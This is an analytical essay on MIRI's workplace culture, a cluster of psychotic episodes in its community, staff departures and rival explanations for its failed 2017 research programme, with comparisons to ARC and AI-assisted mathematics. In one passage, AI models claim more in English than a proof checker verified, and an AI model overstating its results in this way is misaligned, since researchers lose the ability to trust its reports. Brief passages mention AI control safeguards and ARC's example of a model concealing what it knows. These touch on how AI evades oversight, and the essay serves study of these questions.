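Some people in any large group will become psychotic, whatever its culture. *International Incidence of Psychotic Disorders, 2002–17* (Hannah Jongsma, Caitlin Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies from many countries and found about 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year. If the close circle around MIRI and CFAR had 200 members, it would have about 0.16 new cases over three years at that rate (200 × 3 × 27 ÷ 100,000). A group of 2,000, roughly the number who ever attended one of CFAR's longer programmes, would have about 1.6.

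If Taylor and the three others she first counted were all new cases of psychosis, there were four cases. Chance alone would produce four or more about 8% of the time in a group of 2,000 people, but only about once in 40,000 times in a group of 200. The same four cases can therefore look like mild bad luck or like proof that something was badly wrong, depending on who else is counted in the group. People also tend to decide where a group ends after noticing the cases, which makes almost any cluster look more surprising than it is.

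The general population's rate of psychosis is probably too low for this group. Most of these people lived in Berkeley in early adulthood, when psychosis most often begins, and some used drugs that can trigger it. But even at three times the average rate, the expected number among 200 people over three years would be only about half a case, and four cases would be very unlikely.

A bigger problem is that Taylor counted hospitalisations, which are much more common than new cases of psychosis. People also go into psychiatric hospitals with severe depression or because they are in danger of harming themselves. The US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health has found that roughly 1% of adults receive inpatient mental health treatment in a given year. At that rate, a group of 200 would have about six such cases in three years, counting people once for each year they were treated. Employed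 graduates should have fewer, but four hospitalisations would not be remarkable. Relapses also complicate the count, because they aren't new cases. Zack Davis, who has written about his psychotic break in February 2017, said he had a history of psychiatric problems.

The calculation is more troubling for MIRI's own staff. If about 50 people worked there at some point, they would be expected to have about 0.07 new cases of psychosis from 2017 to 2021. Taylor reports three, counting herself. Two of these reports are second-hand, but if they are accurate and neither case was a relapse, chance is a poor explanation even if the staff were three times as likely as usual to develop psychosis.

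MIRI looked for people who would follow a strange argument to its conclusion and take personal responsibility for acting on it. Such people may have been at higher risk before they arrived, so mental health crises among staff wouldn't by themselves show that working at MIRI made people ill. Separating the two explanations would require comparing staff with similar people who applied and didn't get the job. Nobody has done this, and there are probably too few people for a clear answer.

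### Taylor's explanation

Taylor traces her delusions to her work on AI disasters, which included scenarios of torture on a vast scale. When she became psychotic, she believed she was creating hell. She had also studied how agents should respond to extortion. In 2017 she had fantasies that a MIRI executive would kill her, and found herself working out how agents following different decision theories would respond to a gunman's threat. She says she would have bet strongly against the killing actually happening.

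A critic in the comments doubted that anyone at MIRI had told Taylor to imagine such things. She agreed that nobody had specifically suggested it, but said that the general direction of the research, including an article by Yudkowsky, had implied it. This is a much weaker claim than her statement that thinking about torture scenarios was part of her job, but it's easier to believe, because someone whose work is to prevent the worst outcomes will probably picture them without being told to.

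Soares recalled that he rarely mentioned these outcomes, and usually only because someone else had brought them up. He thought them very unlikely, reasoning that an AI aimed closely enough at human values to produce a recognisable nightmare would almost certainly be aimed well enough to avoid one. He compared it to an archer who can hit a quarter on the far side of the Moon and so can presumably hit a dime. He said he had never thought about such fates in detail and recommended that others didn't either.

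Soares had nonetheless used blunt words like "hellscapes" on purpose. AI safety researchers were then under pressure to talk about household robots breaking lamps so that established scientists would take them seriously, and he wanted people to speak frankly in MIRI's office. He later learned that frank talk of vast disasters might trigger psychotic episodes in people prone to them, and considered this a much better reason to avoid it. He didn't accept that MIRI had caused Taylor's illness, but this was a practical concession. Avoiding such talk hardly hinders research, because a theorist can write a large negative number in an equation without describing what it stands for.

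Taylor blamed the pressure to stay silent more than the subject matter, and found that she became calmer the more she could discuss what had happened. She also feared that colleagues would call her crazy if her philosophical ideas were too strange, although she thought alignment would need strange philosophy. This fear could hurt research even if nobody fell ill, because a theorist who hides her oddest ideas can't get help from colleagues who might be able to distinguish insights from symptoms.

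Her account has several weaknesses as an explanation of what caused the crisis. Drugs and lack of sleep came immediately before it, and either can bring on psychosis in someone at risk. She had left MIRI months earlier, although stress can easily outlast a job. She was also reading about evil and demonic possession, and a chapter about hell in Scott Alexander's novel *Unsong* had disturbed her. She names more than twenty people as influences, including Carl Jung, John von Neumann and Jesus, so her list can't show how much difference MIRI made.

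Taylor was unusually open about how she wrote the December post. She said she had a "political motive" to stop people singling out her friend Michael Vassar, which probably made her write more like a lawyer. Friends helped edit the text, and one supplied the opening paragraph, which says MIRI "coerced" her into seeing herself as immensely powerful and dangerous. She thought the paragraph was true but said she couldn't have written it herself. The detailed stories later in the post are therefore better evidence than its opening summary.

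### Alexander's explanation and what he changed

Alexander commented on the October post that most, and perhaps all, of the people in the cluster had been involved with Vassar's circle or with the breakaway group, which he regarded as an offshoot of it. He alleged that the circle taught people to distrust ordinary society, particularly MIRI and CFAR, encouraged them to take psychedelics, and discouraged them from seeing psychiatrists. He didn't think Vassar meant to make anyone psychotic. He noted that, as a psychiatrist, he was "obviously biased".

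Several people who had been psychotic answered for themselves:

- **Zack Davis** said that Vassar had nothing to do with causing his break. Vassar had recommended psychedelics to him, but he had refused.
- **Devi Borg** mainly blamed her own casual drug use, and said that Vassar had told her off for it.
- **Eric Bruylant** said that Vassar had been central to his delusions but was only a medium-sized part of the cause, along with extreme physical and mental stress. The two had spoken very little.
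- **Taylor** had tried psychedelics before she knew Vassar well, and already felt that people at work were behaving harmfully. She wrote that the friends who decided to send her to hospital were in touch with him at the time.

Patients can be wrong about why they fell ill, and friends of Vassar had a reason to defend him, but they knew things that Alexander didn't. Davis also produced a message from 9 October 2017 in which Vassar asked him how similar Davis's case was to Taylor's and wrote, "We really don't want this happening so frequently." The message is hard to reconcile with Alexander's claim that the circle mostly treated borderline psychosis as a success. However, Taylor wrote that a medicine Vassar suggested for her sleep made the psychosis worse, though she considered it a reasonable guess at the time.

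Alexander changed his position after talking to Vassar. In an update to his comment, he wrote that they agreed there had been a cluster of related psychoses in about 2017, all in the same broad part of the community. That part of the community included many mathematical people and some whom Vassar had influenced, but Vassar might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others then spread, but Vassar denied this.

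After looking into the matter further, Alexander wrote that he generally agreed with Taylor's facts about Vassar's circle, though not with many of her interpretations. He now thought that Vassar's ideas and psychedelics may have contributed to her problems but were not their only cause. This was a far narrower claim than his earlier comment, which had turned readers against Taylor's post. He added that he knew nothing about the climate at MIRI, so the earlier comment was never evidence about conditions in its office.

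Vassar's friends may also have been prone to psychosis for reasons other than his influence. Davis recalled Vassar saying that he sought out people who score high on psychoticism, a personality trait linked to unusual and nonconforming thought. If so, more of his friends than usual would have become ill even if he had been a good influence on all of them. Another commenter had seen Vassar help in a fair number of crises that ended well, and pointed out that nobody hears about those. MIRI's defenders could make a similar argument about the people it hired.

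Neither explanation covers every case. Vassar's influence can't easily explain what happened to the two former MIRI employees, who by Taylor's account weren't talking to him much, and working at MIRI can't explain the case of the CFAR guest who went to jail. These people shared a wider community in which many read the same essays about catastrophe and some took the same drugs. Its members also admired one another for taking ideas seriously, a habit that is useful in theoretical work but dangerous after several nights without sleep.

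The dispute has continued in *Evil is bad, actually*, a forum post online by May 2026 whose writer also had a psychotic break years ago and blames people around Vassar. Its accusations against individuals are unproven. The post also argues that Vassar, as a former leader of MIRI, strongly influenced MIRI's early culture. If that is right, Alexander's and Taylor's explanations are less separate than they seemed in 2021, because some of the habits Taylor encountered at MIRI may have come from Vassar.

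In 2025, US prosecutors charged people linked to the breakaway group with murder. Those cases are poor evidence about MIRI, because the group formed in opposition to the rationalist organisations and most of the events took place years later.

### Comparison with doctoral students

Taylor's alternatives to MIRI were Google and a doctorate, and neither would have been a safe choice. *Work Organization and Mental Health Problems in PhD Students* (Levecque et al., 2017) found that about a third of 3,659 doctoral students surveyed in Flanders were at risk of having or developing a common psychiatric disorder, especially depression. Taylor knew someone who had risen high in Google's management and seemed to be in a worse state than she was. A senior engineer there said in the comments that the job had traumatised him, though less than Taylor and Curzi seemed to have been, judging by their posts.

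A survey like the Flemish one can't show whether doctorates make people unhappy or attract people who already are. Sanna Bergvall and colleagues (2024) came closer to an answer in *The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health*, which used Swedish records of prescriptions for psychiatric medicines. Before starting their doctorates, students used these medicines about as much as other people with master's degrees. Their use then rose each year until the fifth, when it was about 40% above its earlier level. It fell afterward, around the time most students finish.

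So widespread anxiety and depression at MIRI would not have set it apart from a university department. In both places, people work on long, uncertain projects under a supervisor whose opinion matters a great deal. But the comparison doesn't excuse the more serious cases. Psychosis is much rarer than depression, and three cases among the staff and former staff of a department of 50 would alarm any university.

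MIRI could also have learned more about itself by using the method of the Swedish study, which followed the same people before, during and after their studies. It could have asked new staff to fill in a short confidential questionnaire and repeat it every year, including for a year or two after they left. The results from such a small group would have been imprecise, but somebody might have noticed that Taylor was getting worse before she left, and she would have had somebody to tell.

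### Who left MIRI, and why

There is no public list of which researchers left MIRI between 2017 and 2021 and why. Until at least early 2020, MIRI hired researchers faster than it lost them. The departures that people have described publicly had quite different causes.

Taylor's departure is the one most clearly connected with the culture. She disagreed with MIRI's leaders about timelines and secrecy, and found the conflicts with colleagues confusing. Soares recalled that she was having a lot of difficulty at work, and that he managed her more closely than usual to see whether they could solve the problems or would have to part ways. She then left of her own accord. Her breakdown came after she left, so it can't have caused her departure, but the two may have shared some causes.

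Her departure also followed a change in MIRI's research priorities. In 2016 she was the lead author of MIRI's agenda on aligning systems built with machine learning. By the spring of 2017 MIRI expected little progress on most of it, and in June she left. A researcher whose subject has become a lower priority might leave even if she liked the workplace. MIRI lost scarce machine learning expertise just as the 2017 programme was starting.

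Other people had different complaints. Taylor mentions a former employee who left in about 2020 and agreed that MIRI was acting against its original mission. That disagreement was about direction, though more open argument in the office might have settled it. Someone who had worked for both MIRI and CFAR wrote that neither job had been a great experience, but for ordinary reasons unrelated to anything in Taylor's post.

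Two well-known researchers left MIRI but kept working on AI safety, so their departures look like a loss only from MIRI's point of view. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2017 he also co-founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers. Buck Shlegeris had worked on research that MIRI kept secret, so he contributed far more to the public record after he left. In 2021 he co-founded Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory that became known for its work on AI control, which designs safeguards meant to hold even if an AI is trying to get around them.

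Taylor also kept working. She helped build the Median Group's forecasting model and continued to write about philosophy and AI, but she no longer had a full-time job in agent foundations or colleagues nearby who were working on the same proofs.

### What the losses cost

Illness probably took up a small share of research time. MIRI had about 50 researcher-years of work between 2018 and 2020, if staffing held up through 2020. If the three people in Taylor's account each lost a full year, that would be about 6% of the total. The figure for MIRI could be lower, since Taylor fell ill after leaving and the others may have too.

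Some researchers contribute far more than others, which an average hides. Garrabrant contributed to most of MIRI's later papers, so a year of his work counted for much more than one-twentieth of the group's public output. Taylor had been similarly productive, and losing someone like her could easily matter more than losing several average researchers.

Taylor's departure explains little of the fall in publications after 2016. If she had stayed and added two papers a year, an excellent rate, she would have made up about a fifth of the drop. From November 2018 she would have needed MIRI's permission to publish them. Most of the drop came from the founders of the 2017 programme, who had stopped writing papers.

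The loss of Taylor's criticism may have mattered more than the loss of her research. She doubted the short timelines, objected to the secrecy, and knew enough about machine learning to question the new programme on technical grounds. A replacement could have written as many papers without raising any of these concerns. By the time she raised them in public, the programme had already failed.

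## Explanations other than culture

In MIRI's December 2020 update, Soares named three things that might have caused the 2017 programme to fail: mistakes in how MIRI carried it out, the difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory. He didn't know which was responsible. Secrecy, deference and fear could easily cause mistakes in execution. They can't make a subject harder or a sound theory false, although they can make people slower to notice that a theory is false.

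Some evidence suggests that execution suffered. Bird Concept, who moderated Kwa's 2023 conversation, had heard past MIRI employees complain of conditions like those of the wartime Manhattan Project, where staff worked on one piece of a plan without knowing enough to understand the whole. Kwa had heard similar complaints, according to Bird Concept and colleagues. An engineer who doesn't know what a component is for can't point out that a simpler one would do. But the complaints are second-hand, and neither Bird Concept nor Kwa said which project they concerned. Execution can also fail for reasons that have little to do with culture, such as inexperience or the loss of important staff.

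### Whether the problem was too hard for anyone

If the subject was too hard, more open groups should have struggled with it too, and MIRI would probably have failed however it treated its staff. MIRI put in about 50 researcher-years across all its projects from 2018 to 2020. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 researcher-years on average, and a breakthrough is equally likely in each of them. A healthy group would have about a 5% chance of solving it in 50 researcher-years. If a bad culture halved everyone's productivity, the chance would drop to about 2.5%, so the group would almost certainly fail either way. For a problem that takes 50 researcher-years on average, the same loss would cut the chance from 63% to 39%. Culture could therefore have decided the outcome only if MIRI had a realistic chance of success.

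Kwa thought some research problems are harder because approaches that are both workable and relevant are more difficult to find. He had talked to dozens of people at ICML, a large machine learning conference, and believed that the average author there would switch from such a problem to one that would yield a paper. Alignment researchers have less freedom to switch because their goal is fixed. Staying with a hard problem would partly explain a low rate of publication.

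Kwa also repeated a story from the AI researcher David Bau about biology in the 1940s and 1950s, when people tried to work out the basic mysteries of life from first principles. John von Neumann reasoned that organisms must pass on hereditary information in digital form, but got no further. X-ray images of DNA then revealed far more than theory had. If intelligence is like heredity, theorists at any institution would have stalled until they had better data. Kwa later noted that a reader had added important context to this history. There are also examples of theory succeeding. Before Newton, few people would have believed that an equation as short as F = ma could describe so much motion. Very few people have looked for a comparable theory of intelligence, so MIRI's failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

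### The bet against deep learning

The 2017 programme assumed that an AGI built like today's systems would be too opaque to align. If this assumption was the main mistake, a happier and more open MIRI would have failed too, and the idea should predate the cultural changes of 2017, which it does. Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that Fallenstein had begun the work's predecessor about three years before, and that at least one of the new directions drew heavily on approaches he himself had been considering in 2015. Shorter timelines and stricter secrecy came later, so they can't have produced the idea.

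Paul Christiano made nearly the opposite bet in 2016. He thought researchers should plan for advanced AI built from larger versions of existing methods. Ten years later, deep learning dominates AI, and Christiano considers his description a good one.

That settles which kind of AI came first, but not whether anyone can align it. Christiano himself sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. MIRI may have been right that gradient descent is dangerous but wrong that a small group could replace it in time. The community tended to recruit people who already agreed with MIRI, which probably protected that bet from criticism, so culture may have prolonged the mistake without causing it.

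### Inexperience, departures and easier results

Kwa became convinced that general research experience matters a great deal. His team studied symbolic reasoning, an older approach to AI that uses explicit rules, and wrote from scratch a program for solving logical constraints. But the team read only a few papers, and Kwa still didn't know why most earlier efforts at symbolic reasoning had failed. He advised anyone considering a similar project to get a few years of research experience first, and perhaps deep knowledge of another subject, such as machine learning or microeconomics.

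This explanation fits Kwa's team much better than the 2017 programme. Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had spent years on this kind of theory, and their engineers included experts such as Edward Kmett. But MIRI had little practical experience of machine learning, as Open Philanthropy noted in 2016, which was a serious gap for a group hoping to replace the field's main method.

The timing of staff departures suggests that they did not cause the failure. Taylor left in 2017, but Soares and Yudkowsky stayed throughout. When MIRI announced in December 2020 that some staff were leaving, it had already decided to change direction, and those people had been particularly suited to the work it was dropping.

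MIRI's output may have declined because it had found the easier results first. If so, the decline should have been gradual, and other people working on the same questions should have slowed down too. Instead, the number of MIRI's technical papers halved in a single year, at least partly by plan. The explanation does fit the kind of results that came later, most of which were new frameworks. It also fits Gillen's experience, because his attempt to model a learning agent in 2023 led him back to problems that MIRI had studied years before.

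### Two programmes in one office

MIRI ran its public work on agent foundations alongside the 2017 programme, under the same leaders and with much the same recruiting. The public work continued to produce results in the year the 2017 programme failed, whereas a culture that made good theory impossible should have ruined both.

Besides Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, MIRI's update for 2020 lists a revised argument by Abram Demski against causal decision theory, the theory that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Demski argues that the theory would lead an agent to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. He called the argument a "large-ish decision theory result". That year the *Journal of Applied Logics* also published a paper by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel on approximating the answers to computations that are too slow to carry out in full.

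The comparison is less decisive because the two programmes also had different aims and different people. The public work faced an easier test, since a new framework counts as progress if it makes a question clearer, while the 2017 programme needed a replacement for gradient descent that worked. More of the 2017 programme was also kept secret. The comparison is therefore evidence against blaming the culture as a whole, but it doesn't rule out secrecy as a cause, because secrecy may have done much more damage to the 2017 programme than to the public work.

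In 2024, MIRI's leaders parted ways with the agent foundations team, whose research was public, because they no longer had enough hope in that research to keep supporting it.

### Christiano's Alignment Research Center

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. It also does abstract theory with a small staff in Berkeley, but it publishes its open problems and much of its reasoning. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ARC's first major question, which was how to get an AI to report what it knows. For example, if a burglar tampers with a bank's security camera, a model that predicts what the camera will show may predict a normal picture even though, on some level, it knows about the burglary. The visitor found the question philosophically sensible but had trouble imagining experiments that would test it on real systems.

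ARC has since moved to a question that is easier to state, which is how to estimate the risk of rare disasters from the way an AI system works. If a system would cause a disaster on one input in a billion, a million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of including such an input. ARC conjectures that estimates based on how the system works can always at least match random sampling for the same amount of computing, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

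*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the idea with whole numbers up to about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 55 of 100 random numbers score +1, sampling gives an estimate of 0.10. ARC's kind of estimator starts by assuming that the two scores are equally common and that each number's score is independent of the others. The 100 results then change the estimate only for those 100 numbers, so the estimated average becomes 10 divided by a billion, or 0.00000001. This is much closer to the real average, which is nearly zero. If the starting assumptions were wrong, the estimate could be terrible. ARC is betting that whenever such assumptions fail, there is an explanation that would correct the estimate.

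ARC has made progress on this. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods that use a model's internals beat naive sampling in ARC's earlier experiments. ARC then turned to simpler networks with random weights, and now has an algorithm that estimates their average output more efficiently than sampling. According to a post listed on Winer's page at ARC, the centre's theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest the post's author had seen since 2022.

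But real AI systems have trained weights, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand how to use the structure that training creates in even one non-trivial case. Winer wrote that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag". Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. MIRI never set itself a comparable public test.

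ARC's history makes MIRI's three years look less damning, because ARC, an open group with an exceptional leader, needed about four years to find a question that gave it a steady supply of concrete problems. But the two groups differed in more than openness, since ARC accepted deep learning as its starting point and could learn from MIRI's published work. Christiano had also written papers with MIRI's researchers and lived among many of the same people, so ARC is a poor test of how theoretical work would have gone without the rationalist community.

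### Kosoy, philosophers and newer groups

Kosoy has pursued one line of theory since before MIRI's programme failed. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she explained that infra-Bayesianism is meant to fill a gap in learning theory, whose standard guarantees usually assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right.

Kosoy now leads research at CORAL and is doing a doctorate on the same subject at the Technion in Israel. She published two papers in 2025. Other recent work has used the theory to build a small learning agent. The agent did better in the worst case than standard agents in an environment whose probabilities were unknown, and it also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem.

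This steady output suggests that the subject wasn't impossible and that its easier results hadn't run out. Kosoy also worked openly and away from Berkeley, but it's hard to attribute her output to those cultural differences because she was unusual in other ways. She had more than 15 years of software engineering experience when AXRP interviewed her, and she was a MIRI research associate when she developed the theory. She was also more optimistic than MIRI about understanding deep learning, and thought there would probably be a good theory of it within a decade.

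Academic philosophers, who are much further from MIRI's culture, have argued about Newcomb's problem in open journals since Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and they still disagree. This suggests that parts of agent foundations are hard under any norms. But universities reward philosophers more for new and careful arguments than for reaching agreement, and few philosophers were trying to write a theory that a programmer could use.

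The newer agent foundations groups are harder to draw conclusions from. After MIRI let its team go, some former members looked for a new organization where they could work together. One network set up to support them raised only small amounts, and most had to apply for money separately. Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow, leads another small group called Dovetail. These researchers are no longer bound by MIRI's secrecy policy, but they have also lost its salaries and offices, and many still belong to the same community. If they make slow progress, lack of money could explain it as well as anything else. One early contributor, whose main idea led to MIRI's result on cooperating programs, now calls agent foundations an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy with little bearing on the AI that companies are building.

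### What AI mathematics shows

Since 2026, researchers who can state a mathematical problem precisely have had much more help from AI in solving it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a February challenge that gave entrants a week to get AI models to solve ten research-level questions. By summer, AI was settling famous questions. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, covered the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture said that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a simple test based on derivatives, another set of polynomial formulas can undo it.

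Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. According to the conjecture, any network that can't be split by removing a single link has a collection of loops that uses every link exactly twice. OpenAI also announced solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. As Willison (2026) notes, each solution cost less than $2,000, though OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success.

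All of these problems had exact statements before AI attempted them. MIRI often had trouble stating its own problems that precisely. Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and that MIRI didn't yet know how to name the alignment problem precisely.

Kwa divided deconfusion into two steps. A researcher first finds two conflicting intuitions, then examines them with philosophy, mathematics and computer science until the conflict goes away. Newcomb's problem is a good example, because the rule that seems right leaves the people who follow it poorer. Kwa became fairly good at examining such conflicts but never learned to find them.

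One exercise concerned a driver who passes a cliff without swerving and feels that they could have swerved, though in a deterministic universe nothing else could have happened. Kwa saw only an ambiguity in the word "could", whereas someone else might have seen the start of a theory of choice. He contrasted his team with researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, who had also started from a conflict, in their case between theorems showing that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what a person wants and the fact that people often correctly guess what others want. Those researchers soon moved on to ordinary theory and experiments, and Kwa guessed that their problem was simpler. Gillen thought the team had turned vague questions into concrete ones quite often, but he too found that making a concrete model was the main bottleneck. When he worked through a tiny example on paper, difficulties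 that had seemed small often turned out to be serious.

AI has already produced results in agent foundations. John Wentworth and David Lorell study natural latents. A natural latent is a summary that captures everything two sets of data have in common and that anyone can work out from either set alone. The temperature of a room is roughly such a summary for the readings of two thermometers. They believed they had proved that whenever a summary involving some randomness comes close to having both properties, a summary calculated directly from the data comes nearly as close. Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a mistake in the proof.

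In 2026, after about a month of experiments with AI models, Lorell obtained a new proof that passed the proof checker Lean. It showed that the calculated summary's error is at most 1,771 times the random one's, and others soon used AI to reduce this factor to less than 7. The first proof was so unwieldy that Lorell declined to write it out in words. One of the people who extended the result doubted that the result was particularly important to the wider research.

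AI also helped a little to find the right question. When someone proposed a different version of the theorem, Claude Opus 5 produced a counterexample, explained why that version failed and suggested another that avoided the problem.

*What comes with cheap math?* describes a less finished project. Its writer and Anson Berns used AI for two months to study when one logical inductor should trust another, as a model of when people can justifiably trust AI. They built on the paper *Deference Done Better*, which defines deferring to an expert as preferring to base any decision on the expert's opinions instead of your own. The writer wasn't confident that AI had made the work faster. Several times, the AI had claimed much more in English than Lean had verified. Their model takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it leaves out one of the difficulties MIRI cared about most. The writer concluded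 that "Human discernment is still a bottleneck". Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that its definitions describe the world well.

The mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) similarly judged in August that AI had begun to improve his mathematical understanding overall, but only slightly.

Now that AI is better at proving theorems, agent foundations should speed up greatly if MIRI mainly lacked people who could prove hard ones. If it mainly lacked good questions, researchers will collect many correct theorems and still progress slowly. The evidence so far favours the second prediction, but it covers only a few months, and AI may soon get better at asking questions too. This makes the difficulty of the research a more convincing explanation of MIRI's record, but it doesn't rule out culture. A proof checker can't detect that a definition misses the point, so researchers still depend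 on colleagues who are willing to say so.

### The explanations compared

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in execution | Similar ideas do better under better management | Second-hand complaints of staff seeing only part of a plan; nobody outside can retry the secret work |
| Too hard for anyone | Groups with other norms struggle too | Mostly true: ARC needed about four years to find productive questions, and philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem |
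| Wrong bet on deep learning | The programme fails even if well run, and the idea predates 2017 | Work began around 2015; deep learning advanced quickly, but nobody has shown that it can be aligned reliably |
| Inexperience | Novices struggle and veterans do better | Fits Kwa's team well, but the 2017 programme's leaders were veterans of this kind of theory |
| Key people left | Departures come before the failure | Soares and Yudkowsky stayed, and the departures announced in 2020 followed the change of direction |
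| Easier results came first | A gradual decline, for everyone | Output halved in one year, while Kosoy and ARC found new results; fits the later shift towards frameworks |
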